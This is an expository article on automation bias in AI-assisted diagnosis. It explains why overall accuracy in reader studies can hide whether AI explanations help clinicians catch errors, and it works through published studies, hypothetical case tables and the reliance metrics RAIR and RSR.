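# Automation Bias and the Measurement of Explanation Effects in AI-Assisted Diagnosis

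## AI-assisted diagnosis, explanations and automation bias

In AI-assisted diagnosis, software analyses a patient's data, most often a medical image, and gives a clinician an AI prediction, such as a disease, a severity grade or a probability of cancer. The clinician makes the final decision. Many systems add an explanation, which is anything on the screen meant to show why the software made its prediction, such as a coloured overlay on the scan or a paragraph of reasoning. Developers hope that explanations will help clinicians catch the software's errors and accept its good suggestions for good reasons. This is hard to test, because a clinician who studies the explanation often writes down the same diagnosis as one who ignores it and adopts the prediction.

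Research on AI-assisted diagnosis is extensive and mostly favourable to AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) identified 140 empirical studies of people working with AI in healthcare, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 88 studies on diagnostic interpretation, 75 reported a positive result on whatever outcome the researchers had chosen.

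### One case in a reader study

The usual test is a reader study, in which clinicians (the "readers") diagnose a fixed set of cases. For each case, the researchers already have a diagnosis that they treat as correct, called the reference standard. It may be based on a biopsy result, an expert panel's verdict, or several years of follow-up without cancer appearing.

*A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* reports a typical two-phase experiment, in which nine radiologists read a set of breast ultrasound images. In an invented example, a radiologist first views an image of a breast lump without AI output. She grades it 3 on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale for breast imaging, and leans towards benign. On this scale, 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. In the second phase, she sees the same image with a malignancy risk of, say, 82% and several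 representative images that the model matched to the lump, each with a score for its contribution to the result. She can keep or change her grade, and she changes it to 4. The researchers compare this decision with the reference standard. If the biopsy found cancer, they record a change from a wrong answer to a right one.

The AI helped, but she saw the 82% and the matched images together, so we can't tell from her score how it helped. She may have noticed that the matched tumours had ragged edges, gone back to the lump and seen a ragged edge there too, or she may have read the number and deferred to it.

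To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, experimenters need a prediction-only condition, in which clinicians see only the 82%. The explanation effect is the difference between decisions made with the prediction plus the explanation and decisions made with the same prediction alone. Of the 88 diagnostic studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 67 compared clinicians working alone with clinicians working with AI, a comparison that by itself measures only the total effect of AI assistance.

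### Kinds of explanation

A heatmap colours the regions of the image that most influenced the prediction. Explanations by similar cases or prototypes, like the matched lumps above, show the patient's image next to past or representative examples that the model treats as similar. A concept-based explanation breaks the prediction down into findings that clinicians already use, such as an irregular margin or an abnormal shadow, and scores each one. A language-model rationale is a written argument for the diagnosis, in prose like that of a colleague's referral letter.

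These explanations also differ in how closely they reflect the software's computation. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes models that people can inspect directly, such as decision trees, from opaque models that need a second method to approximate their reasoning afterwards. In one of Hildt's examples, the developers of three neural networks that sorted brain scans by stage of dementia applied the same after-the-fact method, LIME, to each network. LIME highlighted brain regions that only partly overlapped across the networks, although each network classified more than 82% of the test scans correctly. A doctor who finds such an image convincing may therefore have learned little about whether the prediction is right.

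The clinical evidence is mixed. Strong and colleagues counted 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, researchers reported that visual or case-based explanations improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. In 22, some of which were also among the 38, some formats added mental load or led users to infer more certainty than the system warranted.

### Automation bias

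Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated suggestions and neglect contrary evidence. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers had taken over cockpit tasks such as planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), described pilots' use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot with this bias relies on an alert instead of checking the instruments.

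Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it, as when a radiologist screening for breast cancer overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. A person makes a commission error by following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contradictory information, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot.

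In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the same research programme, Skitka measured both errors in a simulated flight task. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, and half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although they knew that the gauges on their screen were always accurate and that the aid was fallible. Blind faith does not explain this very well, since on average they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%.

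Yet the students did better overall with the aid, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 without it. An aid can raise total performance and produce automation bias in the same people during the same session. Comparing only the totals would have revealed the improvement but not the bias.

Automation bias also occurs with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-labelled suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. This result is relevant to explanations because checking them also takes effort.

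### When following the AI is reasonable

Deferring to software is often sensible. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80 cases in 100 and the software is right on 90, and she can't tell which of them is wrong when they disagree. If she always defers, she gets 90 right, so deferring is a good policy even though it leaves her with ten errors.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two standards for appropriate reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person defers to an adviser whose expected performance is better than their own. The radiologist went wrong ten times by the first standard and never by the second. The paper favours the second because the first depends on how each case happens to turn out. The second standard seems right as an account of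 rational conduct, but clinicians seldom have the knowledge it requires. Software with 90% accuracy overall may do much worse on one hospital's scanner or on one type of tumour, and clinicians need to know its expected accuracy for the patient at hand.

Reliance becomes bias when people neglect contrary evidence. Skitka's students knew their gauges were infallible, so they had little reason to follow a directive that the gauges contradicted. A mammogram has to be interpreted, and a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion about an ambiguous shadow may have weighed the evidence fairly. Some of what researchers call automation bias may also be how clinicians take advice from any source when they are unsure. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar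 extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

A related term, overtrust, means trusting a prediction more than one has grounds to, even if the prediction turns out to be correct. For example, a doctor overtrusts an unfamiliar program if they accept its output because it looks professional. The narrower term over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Researchers can count over-reliance from a table of answers, but they can't detect overtrust in a correct prediction that way.

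### Why copying a correct prediction leaves no trace

A clinician copies an AI prediction by adopting it without checking it against the case or the explanation. Suppose a radiologist copies twenty-one predictions, of which the first twenty are correct and the last is wrong. She gets the first twenty cases right and the last one wrong, although her behaviour is the same throughout. A colleague who examined every image carefully and agreed with the software on the first twenty would have the same perfect score up to that point.

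For this reason, researchers tend to look for automation bias only where the AI is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 study of residents reading breast images, counted a response as automation bias if it matched an incorrect AI suggestion. This rule is practical, but it measures only the rate of harmful copying, not of copying in general. It can also count errors that residents would have made unaided.

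With an accurate system, moreover, any influence that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores. The AI in the advice experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) was right on 75% of trials, so greater adherence by itself produced more correct decisions. An explanation that only made clinicians more compliant could pass for one that made them more discerning. (If the predictions alone already bring clinicians close to a perfect score, even a useful explanation has little room to show its worth, which is known as a ceiling effect.)

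In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave a reason each time they revised a mammogram reading after seeing the AI output. Revisions of the BI-RADS category were split fairly evenly among those made because the AI had highlighted a finding the resident had overlooked, those made because the resident trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, and those made for other or unclear reasons. When only the resident's confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Self-reports are weak evidence of the residents' actual reasoning, but they suggest that identical revisions can have quite different causes.

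### The mammography experiment of Dratsch and colleagues

The best-known measurement of automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

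| Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | about 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with five months of practice performed almost the same as those with more than ten years of it when the suggestions were correct, but scored more than 25 percentage points lower when the suggestions were wrong. A test with only correct suggestions would therefore have made all three groups look equally good at reading mammograms. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the beginners' median rating was nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill. Given those ratings,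 some of their deference looks reasonable by the strategy-graded standard.

The percentages do not apply to ordinary practice. The researchers wrote the suggestions instead of using an AI, and, as Sánchez notes, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also did not read the same mammograms unaided, so the 19.8% includes both errors the suggestions caused and errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

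The experiment also did not test the effect of explanations. Figures released with RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that the interface displayed a heatmap, which readers could turn off. But Dratsch and colleagues did not compare readings with and without it, so the effect of the heatmap on how persuasive the wrong suggestions were is unknown from their results.

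Later experiments filled some of these gaps. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), for example, included unaided readings. False AI marks reduced the share of aneurysm-free scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. With 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that expertise fully protects readers from automation bias.

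Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial AI product with ten British screening readers who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with AI. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 cancer-free cases that the software had wrongly marked, specificity (the share correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. So these readers were prone to omission errors and showed no sign of the commission errors that dominate the Dratsch results. The difference may be partly due to what the readers were shown. Dratsch's readers saw a heatmap and a suggested BI-RADS category, which was the answer they had to give. The commercial product marked regions of the image with a suspicion score, and the readers still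 had to decide whether to recall the woman.

Another 2026 experiment did vary the explanation. In work described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of an AI's recommendations on 200 mammography examinations by one category. Six radiologists followed the advice in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw it before making their own judgement, and in 17.8% when heatmaps accompanied it. The drop is encouraging for heatmaps, but practice may account for some of it, because the readings with heatmaps came last, after each radiologist had read the same examinations twice. In the other 70% of cases, where the AI's recommendations were unaltered, a radiologist could agree with a correct recommendation after studying the heatmap closely or without looking at it, so agreement does not show whether the explanation changed the decision.

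## How following a correct prediction hides the effect of an explanation

An explanation can change clinicians' accuracy by one amount on cases where the AI is right and by another on cases where it is wrong. A study that reports a single accuracy figure blends the two. Suppose the AI is right on a share *p* of the cases in a reader study. Then:

explanation effect = *p* × (change in accuracy where the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (change in accuracy where the AI is wrong)

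Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases, and that adding an explanation to its prediction raises clinicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points where the AI is right and lowers it by 10 points where the AI is wrong. The overall effect is (0.8 × 5) − (0.2 × 10) = 2 points. The explanation appears to help, even though clinicians who see it catch fewer of the AI's errors than those who see only the prediction.

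### How more copying raises accuracy

With a yes-or-no diagnosis, a clinician who agrees with the AI is right only when the AI is right. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases, and an explanation makes clinicians agree with it 10 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy rises by 10 points in the cases the AI gets right and falls by 10 points in the other 20%, so overall it rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, even though they have become no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. In general, if the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases, *d* extra points of indiscriminate agreement change accuracy by (2*p* − 1) × *d* points, which is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

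Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derived this relationship and used a hypothetical study to show how much an accuracy gain can conceal. The AI in their example is right on 70% of cases. People who can't tell its good advice from its bad advice follow it half the time and are right half the time. Two explanations each raise their accuracy to 60%, so comparing accuracy alone would show no difference between them. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and reject every wrong one. With the second, they follow 90% of the recommendations, including every wrong one, and reject only correct ones.

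### A worked example with 100 cases

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases with a yes-or-no diagnosis, an AI is right on 80. Clinicians working alone are right on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20. They therefore disagree with the AI on 30 cases, of which the AI is right on 20 and the clinicians are right on 10.

Once they see the prediction, they adopt it in 90% of these disagreements, correcting 18 of their 20 mistakes and abandoning 9 of their 10 correct answers. Their total rises from 70 to 79 correct answers, with 78 on cases where the AI is right and 1 where it is wrong. Adding an explanation can produce at most 2 more correct answers where the AI is right, but up to 19 more where it is wrong.

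The last three rows of the table show what three invented explanations might do.

| What clinicians see | Right answers where the AI is right (of 80) | Right answers where the AI is wrong (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Prediction only | 78 | 1 | 79 |
| Prediction and an explanation that makes them adopt every prediction | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Prediction and an explanation that makes them warier of the AI | 73 | 6 | 79 |
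| Prediction and an explanation that exposes five of its errors | 78 | 6 | 84 |

The explanation that makes clinicians adopt every prediction raises their accuracy by one point, entirely because they copy the software more often. They then do exactly as well as the software alone. The explanation that makes clinicians warier has no effect on overall accuracy, because they lose five correct answers when the software is right and gain five when it is wrong. In the formula, this is 0.8 × (−6.25) + 0.2 × 25 = 0.

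Most hospitals would want only the explanation that exposes errors. But if the researchers had tested only the 80 cases on which the AI is right, that explanation would have looked useless (78 correct with it and 78 without), and the explanation that produces blind copying would have scored highest.

### Opposite changes in real experiments

Something close to this cancelling has been measured, mostly outside medicine. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to judge from a short table of facts either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

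Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. When the researchers later separated the cases by whether the AI was right, they found that agreement with wrong predictions had risen at least as much as agreement with right ones. The model was right roughly 70% of the time, so an equal 10-point rise in agreement on all cases would add only 4 points to accuracy, because the added errors would offset part of the gain. A study can easily miss a difference that small.

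*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports "two compensating effects" of showing predicted outcomes alongside recommendations. Participants who saw predicted outcomes overrode 29.1% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 35.1% across all three conditions, but they also followed 83.8% of the correct ones, compared with 81.6%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, the kinds of AI assistance that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Raters avoided that trade-off only when they saw the evidence the assistant had gathered but not its verdict.

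Researchers have measured opposite changes among medical students too, in an experiment described under "Randomising who sees an explanation". But a total change near zero doesn't always hide opposite effects. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reported accuracy of 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, with no significant evidence that accuracy changed in opposite directions for right and wrong predictions.

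### The ceiling effect

In the worked example, clinicians who see only the prediction get 78 of the 80 AI-correct cases right, so even a perfect explanation could add only two correct answers. They get only one of the 20 AI-wrong cases right, so an explanation that made them trust the AI even more could lower that count only from one to zero.

The effect of an explanation is harder to detect when the AI is more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated how accurate a person can be when following 70% of the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time. The person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow. If both figures are 90%, the range shrinks to between 80% and 100%, and it becomes harder to distinguish discerning users from careless ones.

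Experimenters can partly avoid a ceiling effect by choosing harder cases or by recording a finer measure than right or wrong answers. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a test of software that recognises genetic syndromes from facial photographs, also measured participants' confidence. Accuracy followed similar trends whether people saw the prediction alone or with an explanation. But average confidence rose more with the explanation when the AI was right (by 0.409 compared with 0.296) and fell more when it was wrong (by 0.154 compared with 0.056). A useful explanation ought to produce this pattern, though the standard errors were so large that the difference may be noise.

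### Drug doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recorded drug doses, which can shift by small amounts. Their 86 intensive care doctors read the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Earlier experiments on medical explanations had mostly used diagnoses with a known answer. The researchers wanted a problem without a known answer, and they chose sepsis because doctors treat it in widely varying ways.

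After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients, some under each of four conditions. In the baseline condition, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In the other three, the screen also showed either the range of doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five patient features that ranked highest when the model assigned the patient to a group of similar patients. The researchers included other doctors' doses to test whether participants responded to AI advice in particular or to any extra information. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses patient by patient.

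| Added to the patient's data | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Both AI conditions differed significantly from the baseline, but the condition showing other doctors' doses did not. The explanation had no significant effect beyond that of the recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues suggested a ceiling effect as one possible reason, since most doctors may already have been following the recommendation as much as they were going to without an explanation. They also suggested that such a basic explanation may have been unpersuasive, or that doctors tired by many demanding decisions may have settled early on a rule of thumb for using or ignoring it. Several participants commented that the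 listed features made little physiological sense.

The ceiling seems the less likely reason. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55 on average and senior doctors at 2.16, which suggests that their trust wasn't at its maximum. This is only a hint, because attitudes to AI didn't predict the doses. The two groups rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 and 1.97. They also spent about as long on a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), which would fit doctors who barely read it. A ceiling would require that doctors who saw only the recommendation were already prescribing close to it. The table can't show whether they were, because it reports how far doses moved from baseline in either direction, not how far they remained from the AI's dose.

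The formula also can't be applied to this experiment, because there is no reference standard for judging whether the recommendations were right or wrong. The observed averages could arise if the explanation moved some doctors towards the AI's dose and others away from it. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledged that they had observed only the information they showed the doctors, the doctors' prescriptions and the doctors' self-reports. They proposed having doctors think aloud in future work.

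The same group then tested deliberately safe and unsafe recommendations in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024). In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a physical simulation stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they did not stop every unsafe one. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no more at the explanations that came with them.

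### Different routes to the same answer

Harder cases and finer scales can reduce a ceiling effect, but they don't show how a clinician reached a correct answer. Let *c* be the share of cases in which clinicians copy the prediction, and let *q* be their accuracy when they don't. On cases where the AI is right, their accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*. In the worked example, this is 78 out of 80, or 97.5%.

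Clinicians who copy the AI's prediction 90% of the time, and otherwise do as well as they do alone (75%), would score 97.5% on the 80 cases where the prediction is correct, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975. So would clinicians who copy half the time and are 95% accurate when they check, and clinicians who never copy and check every case with 97.5% accuracy. The score alone therefore can't determine how often clinicians copy or how accurate they are when they check. If an explanation moved clinicians from the first group to the last, it would be a major success, but they would still get 78 of the 80 cases right.

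The same ambiguity applies to reported improvements. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would be under control, first alone and then with a model's predictions and explanations. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but any mixture of copying the model's predictions and checking them could have produced the rise.

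Asking for the clinician's own diagnosis before showing the prediction helps only where the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when they agree. In the worked example, the clinician's diagnosis and the prediction agree on 70 of the 100 cases, with both right in 60 and both wrong in 10.

To learn more, researchers need evidence besides participants' answers. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recorded where 56 medical students and doctors looked and clicked while judging 24 chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs (*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*). The AI's advice was wrong on six of the images. Half the participants could open a card that listed the region to inspect and the signs to look for.

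Without the card, participants followed the wrong advice in about 49% of trials. In 37.5% of trials they did so without any recorded check, and in about 11% they zoomed in on the image first. A researcher looking only at the answers would have counted the full 49% as copying. With the card available, participants followed the wrong advice without a recorded check in 31.0% of trials. They also looked back and forth between the wrong advice and the image more often (8.52 times per trial compared with 6.04) and spent almost a second longer on the image.

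These actions are better evidence of how a reader reached a diagnosis than the diagnosis alone, but they are still indirect. A reader can study an X-ray closely without zooming in, or glance back and forth without thinking. Opening the card also counted as a check, and only one group had a card, so the fall from 37.5% to 31.0% is partly due to how checks were counted.

### Chest X-rays with only correct advice

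In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared advice with and without an explanation. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians, a group that often reads chest X-rays but has little formal training in doing so. Each participant reviewed eight cases with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. In four cases, chosen at random, arrows on the X-ray also marked the area that supported the diagnosis. Half of the participants read that the advice came from an AI, and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. The researchers analysed six cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

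All of the advice was correct, so *p* equals 1, the second half of the formula is zero, and accuracy is the same as agreement with the advice. Participants said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and the researchers counted agreement, with or without a slight modification, as accurate. Disagreeing took more work because participants then had to supply another diagnosis, and extra work discouraged corrections in the experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

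The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the arrows had no effect). Among the radiologists, the gain was 3.41 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues suspected a ceiling effect, since radiologists given arrows and advice labelled as AI were right 94.6% of the time. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help even the radiologists substantially. Gaube and colleagues also suggested that radiologists may not need arrows once they know from the written findings where to look.

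The researchers left out wrong advice because they wanted to test an ideal scenario in which advice almost never fails. They also feared that, with only eight cases, a single visible mistake would lead participants to stop trusting the adviser and dismiss good advice too. In their previous experiment with the same X-rays, physicians had often failed to reject wrong advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two experiments in the one condition they shared, so the researchers concluded that the new participants would probably have failed to reject wrong advice as well.

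That is a fair inference about advice without arrows, the condition the experiments shared. It leaves open whether arrows make wrong advice more convincing, by tying it to a specific spot on the image, or less convincing, by directing the physician to a spot where there is nothing to see. Gaube and colleagues called for tests with incorrect advice.

Suppose the 5.66-point gain carried over to an AI that is right on 90% of cases. By the formula, arrows would still raise overall accuracy unless they lowered physicians' accuracy by more than about 51 points on the remaining 10%. For an AI that is right on 80% of cases, the limit falls to about 23 points. Arrows may therefore be worth having with very accurate software even if they make its mistakes more persuasive, but this evidence does not show how large that effect is.

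### Too few errors to learn from

Wrong predictions are the most informative cases, but accurate software makes few of them. Even fewer are useful, because a wrong prediction can lead a clinician to abandon a correct answer only if the clinician already had one. In the worked example, 10 of 100 cases meet both conditions.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, which tested a language-model system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer and rating whether each citation supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 decisions, 171 began with the physician wrong and the system right, while only 48 began with the physician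 right and the system wrong.

The most worrying result in the paper comes from those 48 decisions. When physicians judged that no citation supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one citation did support it, they kept their own in 8 of 23, or 34.8% (95% confidence interval 17.2% to 52.6%). Chanda and colleagues call these estimates imprecise and observational. The physicians rated the citations after seeing the system's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have been readier to judge that the citations supported it. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment had no prediction-only condition for measuring an explanation effect.

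Researchers need about 96 relevant decisions to estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points either way. If 48 of every 736 decisions are relevant, they need to collect nearly 1,500 in total, or 16 answers from each of 92 physicians. Comparing two conditions requires that many in each, and more if one physician's answers tend to resemble each other.

Rare errors also have little effect on overall accuracy. If an AI is right on 95% of cases, an explanation that lowered readers' accuracy by 20 points on the wrong predictions would reduce their overall accuracy by only one point. A gain of just over one point on the other cases would hide that loss. Researchers can add errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, but Han and colleagues limited theirs to a quarter of the trials because they expected that readers would distrust an AI from the start if it was wrong half the time.

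## Recording the clinician's own diagnosis first, and measuring reliance

A clinician whose final diagnosis matches the AI prediction may have followed it, or she may have reached the same diagnosis without it. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what she would have diagnosed unaided. They can ask for her diagnosis before she sees the prediction (a human-first study), instead of showing her the prediction from the start (an AI-first study). Or they can have her read the same cases without AI in a separate session, usually some weeks apart.

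A lung pathology trial shows how often clinicians can agree with an AI before seeing its output. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from digitised tissue slides, once alone and once with the AI's predicted label on the screen, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it, over 5,264 pairs of readings. The paper reports an "adoption rate" of 93.0%, the share of assisted diagnoses that matched the displayed label. But when the pathologists worked alone, they and the AI both gave the correct diagnosis in 82.6% of cases, so most of the agreement counted as adoption would have occurred without the label.

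### Eight paths from first answer to final answer

The clinician's first answer, the AI prediction and the clinician's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible paths. The table shows how often each path occurred in the lung trial and in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. In the dermatology study, 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer with its citations. The counts are calculated from the totals in the two papers.

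| First answer | AI prediction | Final answer | Meaning | Lung pathology | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement, no information about influence | 4,327 | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Loss that the AI did not suggest | 20 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correction | 473 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction | 324 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice resisted | 22 | 31 |
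| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harm | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correction without the AI's help | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared failure, little information | 82 | 44 |

The first path accounts for 82.2% of the assisted observations in the lung trial, and none of these can show whether the pathologist copied the label.

The four paths where either the clinician's initial diagnosis or the AI's is right, but not both, are much more informative. They make up 831 of the 5,264 observations in the lung trial and 219 of the 736 in dermatology. Even on these paths, a clinician who corrects a wrong diagnosis may have checked the AI's answer or just copied it.

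The AI's errors also look less harmful in the paths than they would if every match with a wrong prediction counted as automation bias. The displayed label was wrong in 120 observations, and the final diagnosis matched the wrong label in 93 of them (77.5%). Only 12 of the 93 were changes from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI.

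This happened because the pathologists and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong. Working alone, the pathologists were wrong in 72% of the observations where the AI was wrong, compared with 15% of those where it was right. The 120 observations come from 15 cases, each read by eight people, so a few unusually hard slides could explain much of the pattern.

However, the AI may have influenced some of the 81 shared failures. In 36 of them, the pathologist was choosing between two diagnoses, so the wrong answer she gave without the AI must have been the same as the AI's. The other 45 come from a task with five possible sites for the original tumour, where a pathologist could have moved from one wrong site to the AI's different wrong site, and the eight paths would show no change. For diagnoses with many options, researchers therefore need to record each answer as well as whether it was right.

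### Agreement rate, switch rate, RAIR and RSR

Researchers condense the paths into a few rates, which differ mainly in what they divide by.

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI ÷ all decisions

switch rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ decisions where the clinician first disagreed with the AI

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the clinician ends up right ÷ cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

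relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the clinician stays right ÷ cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

In the hypothetical 100 cases from the previous section, clinicians' initial diagnoses matched the AI's prediction in 70. In the other 30, they corrected 18 of their 20 mistakes and gave up 9 of their 10 correct answers after seeing the prediction. The agreement rate is therefore (70 + 27) ÷ 100 = 97%, and the switch rate is 27 ÷ 30 = 90%. RAIR is 18 ÷ 20 = 90%, and RSR is 1 ÷ 10 = 10%.

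The next table applies the same arithmetic to the three invented explanations, assuming that clinicians who already agreed with the AI kept their answers.

| What clinicians see | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 79% | 97% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| With an explanation that makes them adopt every prediction | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
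| With an explanation that makes them warier | 79% | 87% | 57% | 65% | 60% |
| With an explanation that exposes five errors | 84% | 92% | 73% | 90% | 60% |

Agreement does not measure performance. It falls from 97% to 92% with the most useful explanation and rises to 100% with the one that produces blind copying. The switch rate improves on agreement by leaving out cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, but it still counts good and bad switches together. RAIR and RSR separate them. They also distinguish the first and third rows, which have the same accuracy.

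RAIR and RSR have to be read together. If a clinician switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share *s* of disagreements, regardless of who is right, her RAIR is *s* and her RSR is 1 − *s*. The two then add up to 100%, as they do with the prediction alone in the example (90% + 10%). A sum above 100% means that she switched more readily when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

In the dermatology study, RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, which sum to about 129%. Chanda and colleagues, who took the two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, conclude that the physicians were discriminating and did not simply defer. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the citations helped them discriminate. Clinicians often have some sense of which of their answers might be wrong. If they defer when unsure and keep their own answer when confident, the sum will exceed 100% even if they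 never look at an explanation. In the lung trial, where the pathologists saw only a label, the counts give a RAIR of 59% and an RSR of 65%, which sum to 124%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the lung result shows that people can be selective without an explanation.

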